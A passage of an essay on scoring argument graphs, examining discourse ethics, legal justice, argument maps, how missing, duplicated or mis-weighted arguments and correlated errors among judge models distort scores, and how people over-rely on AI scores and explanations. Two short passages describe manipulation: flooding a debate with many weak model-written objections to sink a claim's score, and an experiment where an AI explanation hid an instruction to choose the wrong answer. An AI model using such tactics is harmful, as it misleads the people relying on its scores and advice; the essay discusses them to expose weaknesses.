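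Bench-Capon's method makes the preference visible, but it is crude. Someone who ranks safety first has to accept Detain in the last row whether the law would affect ten people or ten thousand, because the method compares values without measuring how much of each is at stake. Most people's views on detention probably depend on the numbers. The method also gives each argument only one value, although preventing terrorist attacks would protect people's liberty as well as their lives.

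An argument's structural strength also doesn't determine whose ranking of values should count. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that when one person tries to persuade another, the listener's ranking decides. When a group has to make a joint decision, no member can impose a ranking on the others, so the group also has to find one that everyone can accept.

### When agreement helps make a rule right

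Discourse ethics, a theory developed by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, offers the best reason to think that argument itself can settle what people ought to do. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, holds that a norm can claim to be valid only if everyone concerned could accept it in a practical discourse, an open discussion about how to act. For moral norms, this means that everyone could freely accept the foreseeable consequences of general compliance for each person's interests and values. The discussion has to meet four main conditions:

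1. Nobody who could make a relevant contribution is excluded.
2. Everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute.
3. The participants mean what they say.
4. Nobody is under pressure, so only the better reasons decide who says yes or no.

Surviving objections is at best evidence that a factual claim is true. If a whole village agrees that milk cures coughs, their agreement has no effect on whether it does. Habermas thinks norms are different, because acceptance under the right conditions helps make them valid. This is plausible for at least some norms. If everyone in a block of flats freely agrees to be quiet after ten o'clock, their agreement is a large part of the reason they ought to be quiet.

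If Habermas is right, debating could help us more in deciding what we ought to do than in finding out whether milk cures coughs. But a debate about a norm would have to include the people it affects. Language models wrote the arguments in the GRASP study, and the researchers told them which side to take. No one who might spend weeks in a cell took part in the debates about detention, and the models weren't expressing sincere objections.

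Suppose the graph about detention leaves out a baker whom the police held for three weeks by mistake. He might object that he lost his job, that his neighbours still cross the street to avoid him, and that the law offers him no compensation. If the only aim is an accurate score, a researcher can add his argument. On Habermas's view, the more serious problem is that people like the baker haven't had the chance to refuse the norm, so nobody has shown that everyone concerned could accept it. Writing an articulate objection on his behalf might change the score, but it wouldn't tell us whether he accepts the law.

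Scores also combine objections in a way that doesn't fit discourse ethics. In GRASP, the baker's objection would only lower the law's score. In Habermas's theory, only the baker can accept or reject a norm for himself, and the norm fails if he still has good reason to reject it after a fair discussion. Many of the people affected by a detention law may reasonably reject it even if it scores 0.9.

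The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes serious problems with discourse ethics. Habermas originally hoped to derive its principle for moral norms from the rules people already accept when they argue with one another. Almost nobody thinks the derivation works, and he later presented the principle as a hypothesis.

Including everyone is also difficult in practice. The people most affected by embryo editing don't exist yet, so they can't join a discussion about it. Habermas allows participants to speak for absent people by imagining their point of view. But if two people may imagine everyone else's views, it is hard to see why their conversation is much better than one careful person thinking alone. The same question applies to the simulated stakeholders in OmouAI, the policy tool by Vasileiou and colleagues. The simulation may produce objections the user would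 have missed, and if the real stakeholders are alive and reachable, someone can ask them whether those objections are right.

A deeper objection is that people who agree to a fair norm presumably do so because it is fair. The fairness then seems to justify the norm, and the agreement is only evidence that the norm is fair. Habermas replies in effect that moral insight combines discovery with construction, and that there is no moral order independent of us that we could check the result against. Someone who believes in such an order won't be convinced. She would treat even unanimous agreement as at most evidence of rightness, and a structural score as weaker evidence still.

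### Legal decisions and just ones

When values compete, judges use statutes, constitutions and precedents to determine which considerations count. A decision is legally defensible if a competent lawyer can justify it from these sources, but it may still be unjust because it doesn't treat the people involved as they ought to be treated. For example, a judge may have to dismiss a deserving claim because the claimant filed it a day late. The dismissal is easy to defend legally but may be quite unjust.

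Opposite decisions in the same case can both be legally defensible. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that almost a fifth of the cases the US Supreme Court heard between 2000 and 2018 were decided five to four. They argue that when precedents don't determine the answer, judges choose the outcome that better serves the purposes of the law, and judges who rank these purposes differently will disagree. They justify following the majority on the ground that a properly appointed court should reflect its society's prevailing values.

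A society's prevailing values can be wrong. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, an order that excluded Japanese Americans from parts of the West Coast during the Second World War. The majority gave legal reasons based on military necessity. The order was part of a programme that put about 120,000 people in camps. Congress apologised for the programme in 1988, and in 2018 Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the decision was "gravely wrong the day it was decided".

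A graph of the legal arguments in such a case could be complete and accurate and still support the majority. Its arguments would be about the powers of the president and the army, and its ranking of values would come from a country at war. If the graph is good, a lawyer can treat a high score as a sign that a position is well defended in legal terms. To decide whether the position is just, she also has to ask whether the law and the values behind it are just.

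### The 2026 dispute over argument maps

Argument maps are graphs meant to help people follow a controversy, often without computing any scores. In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander explains why he always turns down grant applications for such projects. His example is the claim that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if this is true, nobody can conclude that lockdowns are bad without knowing how large the damage was, what other harms and benefits there were, and how to weigh one person's losses against another's gains. Even then, somebody could object that lockdowns violate civil rights whatever their effects. Alexander concludes that a map of claims and arrows makes people's thinking worse.

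Jamie Joyce runs the Society Library, a nonprofit that builds such maps. In the Society Library's *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, Joyce replies that each of these questions can have its own place on the map, with its own evidence and objections. Joyce had the AI model Claude rewrite the reply in Alexander's style. The Society Library's map of the debate about Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence. It took about 8,000 hours of research and was still unfinished when the grant ran out. The Society Library's maps can also use more than 20 kinds of relation, including "qualifies" and "makes less probable", so they are much richer than the diagrams Alexander criticises.

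Joyce is right that a map can include questions about values. For example, it could include the question of whether low-carbon electricity is worth a small risk of a nuclear accident, with evidence about the size of the risk and the amount of electricity. That would help a council member who has to vote and hasn't read 5,000 sources. But two council members could agree on every fact in the map and still vote differently because one is more worried about accidents.

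Joyce mostly accepts this, conceding in the reply that disagreement is often about frames rather than facts and that maps don't resolve that kind of disagreement. Joyce presents maps as a reference, much like an encyclopedia, for people who have to decide, so the dispute is smaller than the two titles suggest.

The Society Library also hopes to compute policies from its maps, using whatever weights people choose, and to find options that avoid irreconcilable conflicts of values. The detention example suggests that this will sometimes work. Before the finding refuted Backlash, the program could have reported that both audiences should reject detention. Afterward, the program could only have reported one answer for each ranking and left the choice to a person.

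Alexander's point about quantities also applies to these computed answers. A council member who ranks safety above cheap electricity still needs to know whether the plant is likely to have a serious accident once in thirty years or once in a million, and how much extra safety she is willing to pay for.

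## How errors in the graph change the score

A formula will score a graph whether or not the graph is correct. Misra and colleagues distinguish errors in building the graph, where arrows and weights may be mistaken, from errors in the rule that turns the graph into scores. Their theorem and axioms concern the rule. They warn that if the models that rate the attacks are biased or noisy, the rankings may inherit those errors.

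Under the axiom of structural locality, an error affects only the arguments that can be reached from it by following the arrows. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) uses a similar principle for gradual semantics, called directionality. In a small graph, a reviewer can use this to work out which mistakes she can ignore. When a judge model rates every pair of arguments, almost all the arguments are connected, so almost every mistake has some effect.

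### Missing arguments

In GRASP's four-argument example, the milk claim scores 0.839. Leaving out one of the other arguments changes its score like this:

| Argument left out | Milk claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.839 |
| Honey objection | 1.000 |
| Winter study | 0.500 |
| Missing studies | 1.000 |

Leaving out an argument against the claim makes the claim look stronger, and leaving out an argument that defends it makes it look weaker. A user who knows only that the graph is incomplete can't tell whether the score is too high or too low.

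Programs that extract arguments from text miss some of them. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) reports that finding the passages that contain arguments is a bigger obstacle than labelling or linking them. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) measured this on web discussions using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of marked passages that are correct with the share of correct passages that the program marks. The best model scored 0.270 after training on the task, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.212 without training. The test counts a passage as wrong if it includes even one extra word. Alfano and colleagues used a model trained specially to mark arguments in debates, with a reported F1 of 0.92, so the result depends a lot on the text and the test.

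A graph can also mislead by leaving arguments out, even when everything in it is correct. Suppose a debate contains four arguments for a proposal and four against, each with a strength of 0.3. Under DF-QuAD, the two sides cancel out and the proposal keeps its base score of 0.5. If an editor keeps all four supporting arguments but only two of the opposing ones, the score rises to about 0.62. A reviewer who checked only the remaining arguments and arrows would not find the omission.

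This kind of selection can be unintentional. Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, note that automated tools trained on limited data can leave out minority opinions and favour popular or frequently repeated arguments. Misra and colleagues guarded against this in their debates by balancing the two sides and asking for arguments from six angles, such as economic and moral ones, partly to avoid near-paraphrases.

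### The same argument counted twice

Suppose one objection attacks a claim at 0.5 and nobody answers it. Then other people repeat it in slightly different words, and the program treats each version as a new argument. The claim's score falls as follows, with a base score of 0.5 where the rule uses one:

| Rule | One version | Three versions | Ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.25 | 0.06 | below 0.01 |
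| Quadratic energy | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| GRASP | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Strongest attack only | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last rule divides 1 by the sum of 1 and the strength of the strongest attack, so repeating an attack doesn't change the score. Other rules do respond to the number of attackers. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) describes one, the card-based semantics, that gives the number of attackers priority over their quality.

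The strongest-attack rule ignores repeated objections, but it also gives a claim that faces ten different objections of equal strength the same score as if it faced only one. In tests by Misra and colleagues on small artificial graphs, the rule broke 29% of the conditions that follow from structural sufficiency, the most of any method they tried, while GRASP broke 0.3%.

When arguments attack each other, a duplicate can keep GRASP's scores from settling. In the detention example, Detain and Don't detain attack each other at full strength and tie at 0.82. If we add a second copy of Detain, each copy attacks Don't detain and so defends both copies, itself included. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, ten rounds of the formula give each copy of Detain about 7.4 and Don't detain about 0.09, and the gap keeps growing. Keeping a tenth of the old score in each round only slows the growth. These settings are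 outside the range that the convergence theorem covers, and the scores never settle. The program would still rank Detain first because of the duplicate.

### False and missing arrows

A single arrow can affect the score as much as a whole argument. In the first version of the milk dispute, the claim has a base score of 0.5, the traditional remedy supports it with a score of 0.4, and the lack of studies attacks it with a score of 0.6. Under DF-QuAD, the claim scores 0.40. If the program omits the attack, the claim scores 0.70. If it labels the attack as support, the claim scores 0.88.

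Such mistakes are easy to make because people often state their position indirectly. Pietroń and colleagues describe a speaker who supports gun rights but wants to keep guns out of the wrong hands. One model gave too much weight to the first half of the sentence and missed its point. Sentences built around words like "but" and "although" were the most frequent source of errors for the three best models.

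Alfano and colleagues looked for implausible arrows by checking which speaker made each argument. They used a small language model, Qwen2.5 7B, to extract relations from ten short debates. When they asked it for the relations directly, 17.75% of the attacks it found were between two arguments by the same speaker, and 14.93% of the supports were between different speakers. Using the probabilities the model assigned to each answer lowered these shares to 7.17% and 1.08%. Some of these arrows may be right, since people do sometimes correct themselves or agree with an opponent. The check also can't detect a false attack between opponents, because opponents are expected to attack each other's arguments.

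### Wrong weights

Even with the right arguments and arrows, a modest change in one weight can reverse a ranking. In the four-argument example, the judge model rated the honey objection's attack on the winter study at 0.3. Suppose it had said 0.55. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, as before, the effect spreads in three steps:

1. The winter study loses more to the objection. Its score is 1 / (1 + 0.55) = 0.645.
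2. The missing-studies argument now has a weaker attacker and a stronger defender. Its score is (1 + 0.5 × 0.55) / (1 + 0.645) = 0.775.
3. The milk claim has a stronger attacker and a weaker defender. Its score is (1 + 0.5 × 0.645) / (1 + 0.775) = 0.745.

| Honey objection's attack | Milk claim | Missing studies | Winter study | Honey objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.839 | 0.650 | 0.769 | 1.000 |
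| 0.55 | 0.745 | 0.775 | 0.645 | 1.000 |

The rating has passed the tipping point of about 0.51, so the milk claim now scores lower than the missing-studies argument. The altered weight is on an arrow three steps from the claim, so someone who checked only the direct attack on the claim would miss the cause.

Base scores can be wrong too. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) points out that under DF-QuAD, an attacker with a base score near 1 almost determines the result by itself. If a claim's only attacker has a strength of 0.95, the claim keeps just 5% of its base score. That may suit a safety rule meant to override everything else, but it makes the result fragile when the 0.95 is a guess. Under quadratic energy, by contrast, a single attacker at full strength only halves its target's score. *Have You Been Convinced?* calls the choice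 of base scores in real discussions critical yet underexplored.

### How well models score relations

Misra and colleagues tested six judge models on 12 pages from iDebate, a website where editors answer each point with a counterpoint. The pages contain 304 texts in 152 such pairs. The models rated every possible attack within a page, giving the true counterpoint's attack an average of 0.756 and other attacks on the same point an average of 0.382.

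The AUC was 0.829, so a random true counterpoint had about an 83% chance of getting a higher rating than a random rival. But a page has about 25 texts, so the counterpoint has about 23 rivals, and if each has a 17% chance of getting a higher rating, about four will on average. The true counterpoint was the top attacker for only 23.1% of points, compared with about 4% by guessing, though it was in the top five for 67.4%.

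The 23.1% probably understates the judges' ability. Each page has points for and against the motion, so some of the rivals are also fair attacks, and a judge may be right to rate one of them higher.

A more serious limitation is that GRASP adds up all the attacks, but the test can't show whether 0.382 is a sensible average for attacks other than the counterpoint. Twenty-three attacks at 0.382 add up to about 8.8, compared with 0.756 from the counterpoint. More than nine tenths of the attack on a typical point therefore comes from ratings that nobody has compared with a human answer.

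The judges agree with one another to a fair extent. Most correlations between their attack matrices were between 0.55 and 0.95, where 1 means the ratings rise and fall together perfectly. But in the debate on technology monopolies, some judges saw at least a slight attack in 95% to 98% of ordered pairs, while others saw one in only 50% to 65%. When Misra and colleagues drew only the attacks above 0.6, the graphs were visibly different.

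Structural sufficiency is a yes-or-no test. If every argument in a graph has at least one attacker, every argument passes, because each attacker is itself attacked. A judge that almost never gives a score of 0 therefore makes the test useless, unless someone picks a cut-off below which attacks don't count. Which arguments pass then depends on the cut-off.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't guarantee the same ranking. If one judge rates every attack in the four-argument example half as high as another, the correlation is 1, but the milk claim now scores 0.814 and the winter study 0.870, which reverses their order. The milk claim depends on its defender, and defence is the product of two attack ratings, so halving every rating cuts the defence to a quarter.

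Older models did worse when they had to find the arrows themselves. In 2025, Sanayei and colleagues gave GPT-4o and three models of similar age the text of debates and asked them to list every attack and support. An answer counted only if both arguments and the type of relation were right. On debates from the play *Twelve Angry Men*, the average F1 was 0.36 without examples and 0.59 with one worked example. On shorter debates from the site DebatePedia, the average was 0.31 without examples and 0.71 with three. The models generally did better on short debates.

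Newer results are better on some tasks, but identifying attacks is still hard. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 models to label 2,407 pairs of passages from student essays as support, attack or neither. The best version reached an F1 of 0.585 averaged over the three labels, but only 0.427 on attacks. Finding 18 of the 42 real attacks and wrongly labeling 24 other pairs as attacks would give roughly that score. With so few attacks in the test, the exact figure isn't very reliable.

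Baba and Chudziak also tried having two models argue about each pair before a third decided. Doing this for every pair corrected 249 labels but made 236 correct ones wrong. It helped more when they used it only for the 14% of pairs where the first model was unsure. When the first model was confident, the debate often led the third model to reject a correct label.

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* reports best scores on summaries of medical trials of about 52 out of 100 for finding links and 46 for detecting relations, still well above the previous best system. In ArgBench, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.597 on 16 tasks that include finding passages as well as relations.

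Models do much better when they only have to classify which side a text is on. In tests by Pietroń and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was right 91.9% of the time on arguments from debate websites, where the choice was "for" or "against", and 78.0% of the time on another collection that also allowed "no argument". Building a graph is harder because two texts can be on opposite sides without one answering the other.

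Some of the errors in such tests are debatable. An annotator reviewed all 442 sentences about abortion on which GPT-5.2 disagreed with the original labels, and found 205 of them borderline. The annotator sided with the model on 87 and counted the other 355 as mistakes. For borderline sentences, a graph may need to record the doubt, since there may be no single correct arrow.

### When judges share a bias

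Judges who make unrelated mistakes tend to disagree, which warns that something is wrong, but a shared mistake produces no such disagreement. Suppose last winter's study tested milk sweetened with honey. The honey objection then has some force, and a careful reader might rate its attack at 0.3. But six judge models all treat "it was about honey" as a flat contradiction and rate it between 0.55 and 0.65. Their rankings agree perfectly, but all six wrongly rank the missing-studies argument as structurally stronger than the milk claim.

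*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much such overlap reduces the value of a panel. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about this many independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The nine judges had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.391, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent judges cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

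All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. On about half of those 51 items, the judges wrongly answered "contradiction". This is worrying for GRASP because its instructions define a full-strength attack as a direct contradiction or strong refutation. If its judges have the same tendency, they will agree on attacks that don't exist.

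*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat less overlap, with ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones even when unanimous. Using different model families, prompts or training runs didn't remove the shared errors. Variety did seem to help a little, since two judges that differed only in their random training seed shared more errors than different models usually did.

Nobody has measured error correlations for GRASP's judges in this way. If they were as high as in these two studies, its six judges would provide only as much information as two or three independent judges. Error correlations can't be inferred from the correlations between attack matrices, because judges also agree when they are all correct.

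Some errors that models share depend on the topic. In the study by Pietroń and colleagues, 43.2% of the three best models' mistakes about the death penalty were neutral sentences read as opposition. For marijuana legalisation, the most common mistake was reading a neutral sentence as support. A program that made these mistakes while building a graph would add false attacks on the death penalty and false supports for legalisation. Comparing the models with one another might not reveal the problem, because they tend to err in the same direction.

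The model that writes an argument and the model that judges it can also share a mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge models mark wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer, especially when the answer comes from a model made by the same company. In the GRASP study, OpenAI and Anthropic each supplied both a model that wrote arguments and a model that judged them. If the writing model and the judging model both treated the same non-existent pilot programme as real, the judge would be less likely to give a high rating to an argument attacking it.

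### Filling a debate with arguments

Someone who wants a particular result can produce many of these errors on purpose. Under DF-QuAD, twenty unanswered objections of strength 0.1 each combine to about 0.88, which lowers a claim from 0.5 to 0.06. Three objections at 0.5 have about the same effect. A language model can write twenty weak objections in seconds, and they take much longer to answer than three good ones.

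In GRASP, adding many irrelevant arguments should have no effect, because judges are supposed to rate irrelevant attacks at 0. If a judge rates them at 0.02 instead, every hundred such attacks add up to 2. If this affects every original argument equally, their scores fall but their order may stay the same, whereas if the irrelevant arguments attack only one side, that side ranks lower.

Adding a single argument can determine which arguments are in Dung's grounded extension. Given any set of arguments that don't attack one another, someone can add a new argument that attacks all the others. If nothing attacks the new argument, the grounded extension consists of exactly the chosen set and the new argument. This works only if whoever builds the graph accepts all the new attacks and nobody replies in time. Prakken's measure of dialectical strength addresses this vulnerability more directly than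 a structural score does, because it counts the ways someone could still successfully attack an argument.

*Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2025) examines a property called addition robustness for methods that rank whole sets of arguments. Roughly, if one set ranks at least as high as another, adding an attack from a member of the first set on an argument found only in the second shouldn't put the second ahead. Some of the methods in the paper violate this property. It covers only one added attack between existing arguments, so a method could satisfy it and still be easy to manipulate by adding many new arguments.

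A rule that resists flooding can also discard real evidence. If one landlord posts the same complaint under 500 names, it should count only once in a fair score. But if 500 tenants each report damp in their own flats, the number of reports is a good reason to think something is wrong with the building. The 500 texts might look almost the same in both cases, so whoever builds the graph has to find out who wrote them.

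## Why people take a score for a verdict

A reader can misunderstand the score of even a correctly built graph. In the impact statement of the GRASP paper, Misra and colleagues warn that people who mistake structural strength for truth, factual validity or ethical correctness may rely on it inappropriately, especially in high-stakes domains.

The warning is based on what the score measures, not on observations of users. Misra and colleagues compared GRASP's scores with votes from old online debates, but the voters never saw a score. The paper acknowledges that its human validation is limited and leaves human studies to future work. Even the studies it proposes would separate structural strength from persuasiveness, so they wouldn't show whether users take a high score to mean that a claim is true.

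A limited search found no study in which people looked at scores from an argument graph and said what they thought the scores meant. It would be easy to show people the milk claim with its score of 0.839 and ask how likely it is that milk eases coughs. For now the evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on how people use other kinds of AI advice and how they judge arguments without scores.

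### Words that also mean "right"

In everyday speech, a "strong" argument usually gives good reason to believe its conclusion. Argumentation researchers use the word to describe an argument's position in a graph, and they also use "accepted", "robust" and "sufficient" in technical senses. A policy adviser who reads that an argument is "structurally sufficient" could easily think it is good enough to act on.

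The study by Vesic and colleagues, in which students rated arguments from "very weak" to "very strong", gives some idea of what people mean by these words. In one task, John and Pierre disagree about how many sets a tennis player should have to win. Gerhard objects that John's proposal would leave the players too tired, and Ichiro says that the tennis association should give young players more money. Nobody attacks Gerhard's or Ichiro's argument, so by one of the study's principles, both should get the top rating. Only 5 of the 41 students who read the text alone gave both arguments that rating, as did only 12 of the 57 who also saw the graph.

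Vesic and colleagues suggest that the students may not have fully agreed with Ichiro. If so, they used "strong" partly to express agreement. Someone who uses the word that way will probably take "very strong" on a screen as a sign that the argument is right.

Researchers sometimes blur the distinction between an argument's strength and its truth. In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen asked people to rate how acceptable a conclusion was on a scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true". Some tools are designed to turn the score into a verdict. ArgLLM, the claim-checking system by Freedman and colleagues, labels a claim "True" whenever its strength is above 0.5, so a user who takes the score for a verdict is using the system as its designers intended.

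### A number that looks like a probability

Most strengths lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities do. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a system that scores arguments about the descriptions AI agents attach to an organisation's data. It states that the strengths are for comparing arguments and are not calibrated probabilities, and its formula shows why a user needs to know this. An argument with base score b and no attackers or supporters gets a strength of:

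1 / (1 + e⁻ᵇ)

An argument with a base score of 0 has a strength of 0.50, and one with a base score of 1 has a strength of 0.73. An argument the assessor considers worthless therefore seems to have an even chance of being right, while one the assessor considers perfect seems open to considerable doubt.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment on how such numbers affect people. In it, 208 people assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites with help from a language model. For each claim, they saw the model's verdict ("True" or "False") and a certainty percentage, and they could open two documents with evidence. Two of the three groups also saw an explanation. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the model's verdict or ask for more research.

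| | Share of decisions to use the AI's verdict |
|---|---|
| The verdict was right | 73% |
| The verdict was wrong | 36% |
| Certainty above 50% | 63% |
| Certainty below 50% | 47% |

The researchers chose the claims so that the AI was right half the time at both levels of certainty. Its certainty was therefore useless for spotting wrong verdicts, but people still used the verdict 16 percentage points more often when the certainty was high. They couldn't have known it was useless, and doing the same with a well-calibrated system would have been sensible. With only eight claims, the evidence may also have happened to be clearer for those with high certainty.

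One claim was that a windmill never produces as much energy as it took to build. The verdict was "False", with a certainty of 31%. The researchers calculated this certainty from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model divided its probability between the two answers. If certainty is 1 minus the entropy in bits, for example, 31% means that the model gave "False" a probability of about 82%. A reader who took the 31% for the probability of "False" would conclude that the claim had a 69% chance of being true, which contradicts the verdict.

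Warren and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that people rely more on a verdict with a higher number beside it. It doesn't show that they read the number as a probability, because the researchers didn't ask participants what they thought 31% meant.

Numbers also made the documents seem more credible. Because the researchers had removed the source names, some participants tried to judge reliability by whether a document contained statistics. A score such as 0.839 may seem more credible for the same reason. Its three decimal places come from arithmetic on inputs that included a judge model's rough rating of 0.3.

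### An explanation of the calculation

An argument graph is also an explanation, because a user can follow the arrows and work out exactly how the program arrived at 0.839. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) complain that many explanations of AI systems don't match what the systems actually compute. That criticism doesn't apply to rules like GRASP or DF-QuAD, which compute the score from the graph the user sees. But Afroogh and colleagues also point out that such explanations generally describe the model rather than the world. A user who has checked every step of the calculation may mistakenly feel that she has also checked the claim about milk.

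People can find an explanation useful even if it adds nothing. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the control group's explanation was a sentence that only repeated the AI's verdict and certainty. Participants in this group still rated its usefulness at 4.7 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.1 for an explanation of the verdict and 5.0 for an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. They also reported using the sentence in 34% of their decisions. Some of them may have been rating the verdict itself, since the sentence contained it.

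However, the real explanations had no clear effect on whether people followed the AI. Participants used its verdict in 58% of decisions when they saw an explanation of the verdict, 52% when they saw one about uncertainty, and 54% in the control group. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which explanations seemed to matter more. The analysis covered 283 people, who predicted whether university students would finish their studies or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer 48% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they still gave up their own correct answer 34% of the time. They could evidently tell good suggestions from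 bad ones to some extent.

Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw how much each piece of information about the student, such as grades or debt, had counted towards it, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text. Among people with no experience of AI, the text multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 and the bar chart by about 4.9, compared with no explanation. Multiplying the odds by 6.5 would raise a 40% chance of switching to about 81%. The highlights had no clear effect, although they conveyed the same kind of information.

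The text made these people more willing to switch without making them much better at deciding when to. They switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. Among people who did have experience with AI, the figures were 51% and 37%.

The true factor for the text is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22. Spillner and colleagues also tested the text and the bar chart in a later round with a different AI model, so the format may not be the only reason for the difference.

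In the later round, one of the explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants missed it. But they had little reason to read on, because the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice on that question, which was also the easiest one. A user who already believes that milk eases coughs may likewise see a score of 0.839 and never look at the graph.

### What a diagram leaves out

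People can easily miss what a finished diagram leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this with a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, such as a flat battery or a fuel problem, with a last branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram estimated that this last branch would account for about 8% of failures. Another group saw the diagram without three of its branches, including the one for ignition faults. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but people put it at only 14%. Experienced car mechanics also underestimated the missing causes.

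An argument graph usually has no branch for other objections. Nobody in the milk dispute mentioned that most coughs clear up by themselves, and a graph of the four recorded arguments doesn't show that this objection is missing. The car diagram is only an analogy, because it listed causes, not arguments, but a reader of an argument graph has even less to remind her of omissions.

Diagrams also shift people's attention from content to structure, as they did for the students judging disputes between historians and between detectives in the study by Vesic and colleagues. This is a risk if important content is missing from the graph, such as a witness's reason to lie.

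The arrows in a diagram may also look more certain than they are. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, asked people to read dialogues and say how the statements were related. In one dialogue, at most half of the participants saw the attacks and supports that the researchers had intended. In the study by Vesic and colleagues, about a quarter of the students matched a short text to the wrong one of three graphs, even after a tutorial. Someone who receives a finished graph doesn't have to make that choice, so she may never discover that she would have drawn the arrows differently.

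### Does a defended argument recover?

A score is also easy to misread if the formula treats attack and defence differently from the reader. In 2010 Rahwan and colleagues tested whether an argument regains its full strength in people's minds once someone has answered an attack on it. One of their examples went like this:

- A: The battery of Alex's car isn't working, so the car will halt.
- B: Somebody changed the battery today, so it is working.
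- C: The garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

People became less confident in A's conclusion after reading B, and only partly regained that confidence after reading C. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues repeated the experiment with more participants and found the same pattern. On their seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.61 for A alone and 5.21 after both B and C. Another group saw all three arguments at once and gave an average of 5.12, so the incomplete recovery doesn't seem to come from reading them one at a time. A third group first read the general rules behind the arguments, for example that a garage can't change a battery when it is closed. Their ratings were higher throughout, but their confidence in A still didn't recover completely.

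In this case, A recovers completely in Dung's grounded extension, recovers only partly under Besnard and Hunter's rule, and can end up above its original score in GRASP. Most of these participants seem to have expected an answered objection to leave some doubt. A reader who expects the same would misunderstand the higher GRASP score.

Partial recovery may support rules such as Besnard and Hunter's, but Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues give several other explanations. People may have thought that A and B attack each other, since a battery that isn't working is also evidence against the claim that it is. They always read A first, which may have affected their confidence. They may also have used what they knew about cars. For example, Alex could have changed the battery himself, in which case the closed garage proves very little.

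The defended argument did much worse in the study by Petrović and colleagues, where it was a bare statement about the weather and came last of the three. The two results are hard to compare, because participants in that study also rated the strength of each argument rather than whether its conclusion was true, and each person saw only one scenario.

People may not share a single rule for judging arguments. Cramer and Guillaume found that some participants used a simple strategy that Dung's grounded semantics predicted very well, while others didn't. A designer who wanted scores to match people's intuitions would first have to choose which group to follow.

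Even a perfect match with people's judgments wouldn't show that a formula was right. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues note that people are generally poor at reasoning about probabilities, and nobody rejects probability theory for that reason. The mismatch matters here because users who don't know the formula's rule will assume one of their own.

### When explanations and diagrams help

Diagrams can also improve people's judgement. In one task by Vesic and colleagues, two people disagree about whether the dress Lady Gaga wore that morning was green or red. The researchers then added two arguments about whether she could win a neuroscience award, which have nothing to do with the dress and so shouldn't affect which of the original arguments seems stronger. In tasks of this kind, students kept their original ranking 73% of the time without a graph and 89% with one. This is an improvement by almost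 any standard, even if one rejects the scoring formulas.

Drawing a graph may also help. *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* reports that people who weren't given a graph followed some of the principles better if they had to draw one.

In the fact-checking experiment, people used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, and the evidence was probably an important reason. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to sources only 10% to 28% of the time. In this experiment, the documents were on the same page as the verdict, which may explain the difference. Some participants also found that the explanations helped them notice errors in the AI's reasoning.

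But explanations may have replaced some of this checking. In the control group, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with real explanations. A graph might have the same effect if following the arrows feels like a substitute for finding last winter's study.

Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means ignoring advice that is right. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, seeing the AI's suggestions raised people's accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%. The AI was right on 11 of the 15 questions, or 73%, so participants would have done slightly better by accepting every suggestion. When their own answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they kept theirs about half the time.

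Scepticism can make people less willing to accept corrections. Participants with experience of AI gave up a correct answer 32% of the time, compared with 40% for those without it. But when the AI was right, they also switched to its answer slightly less often, 47% of the time compared with 51%.

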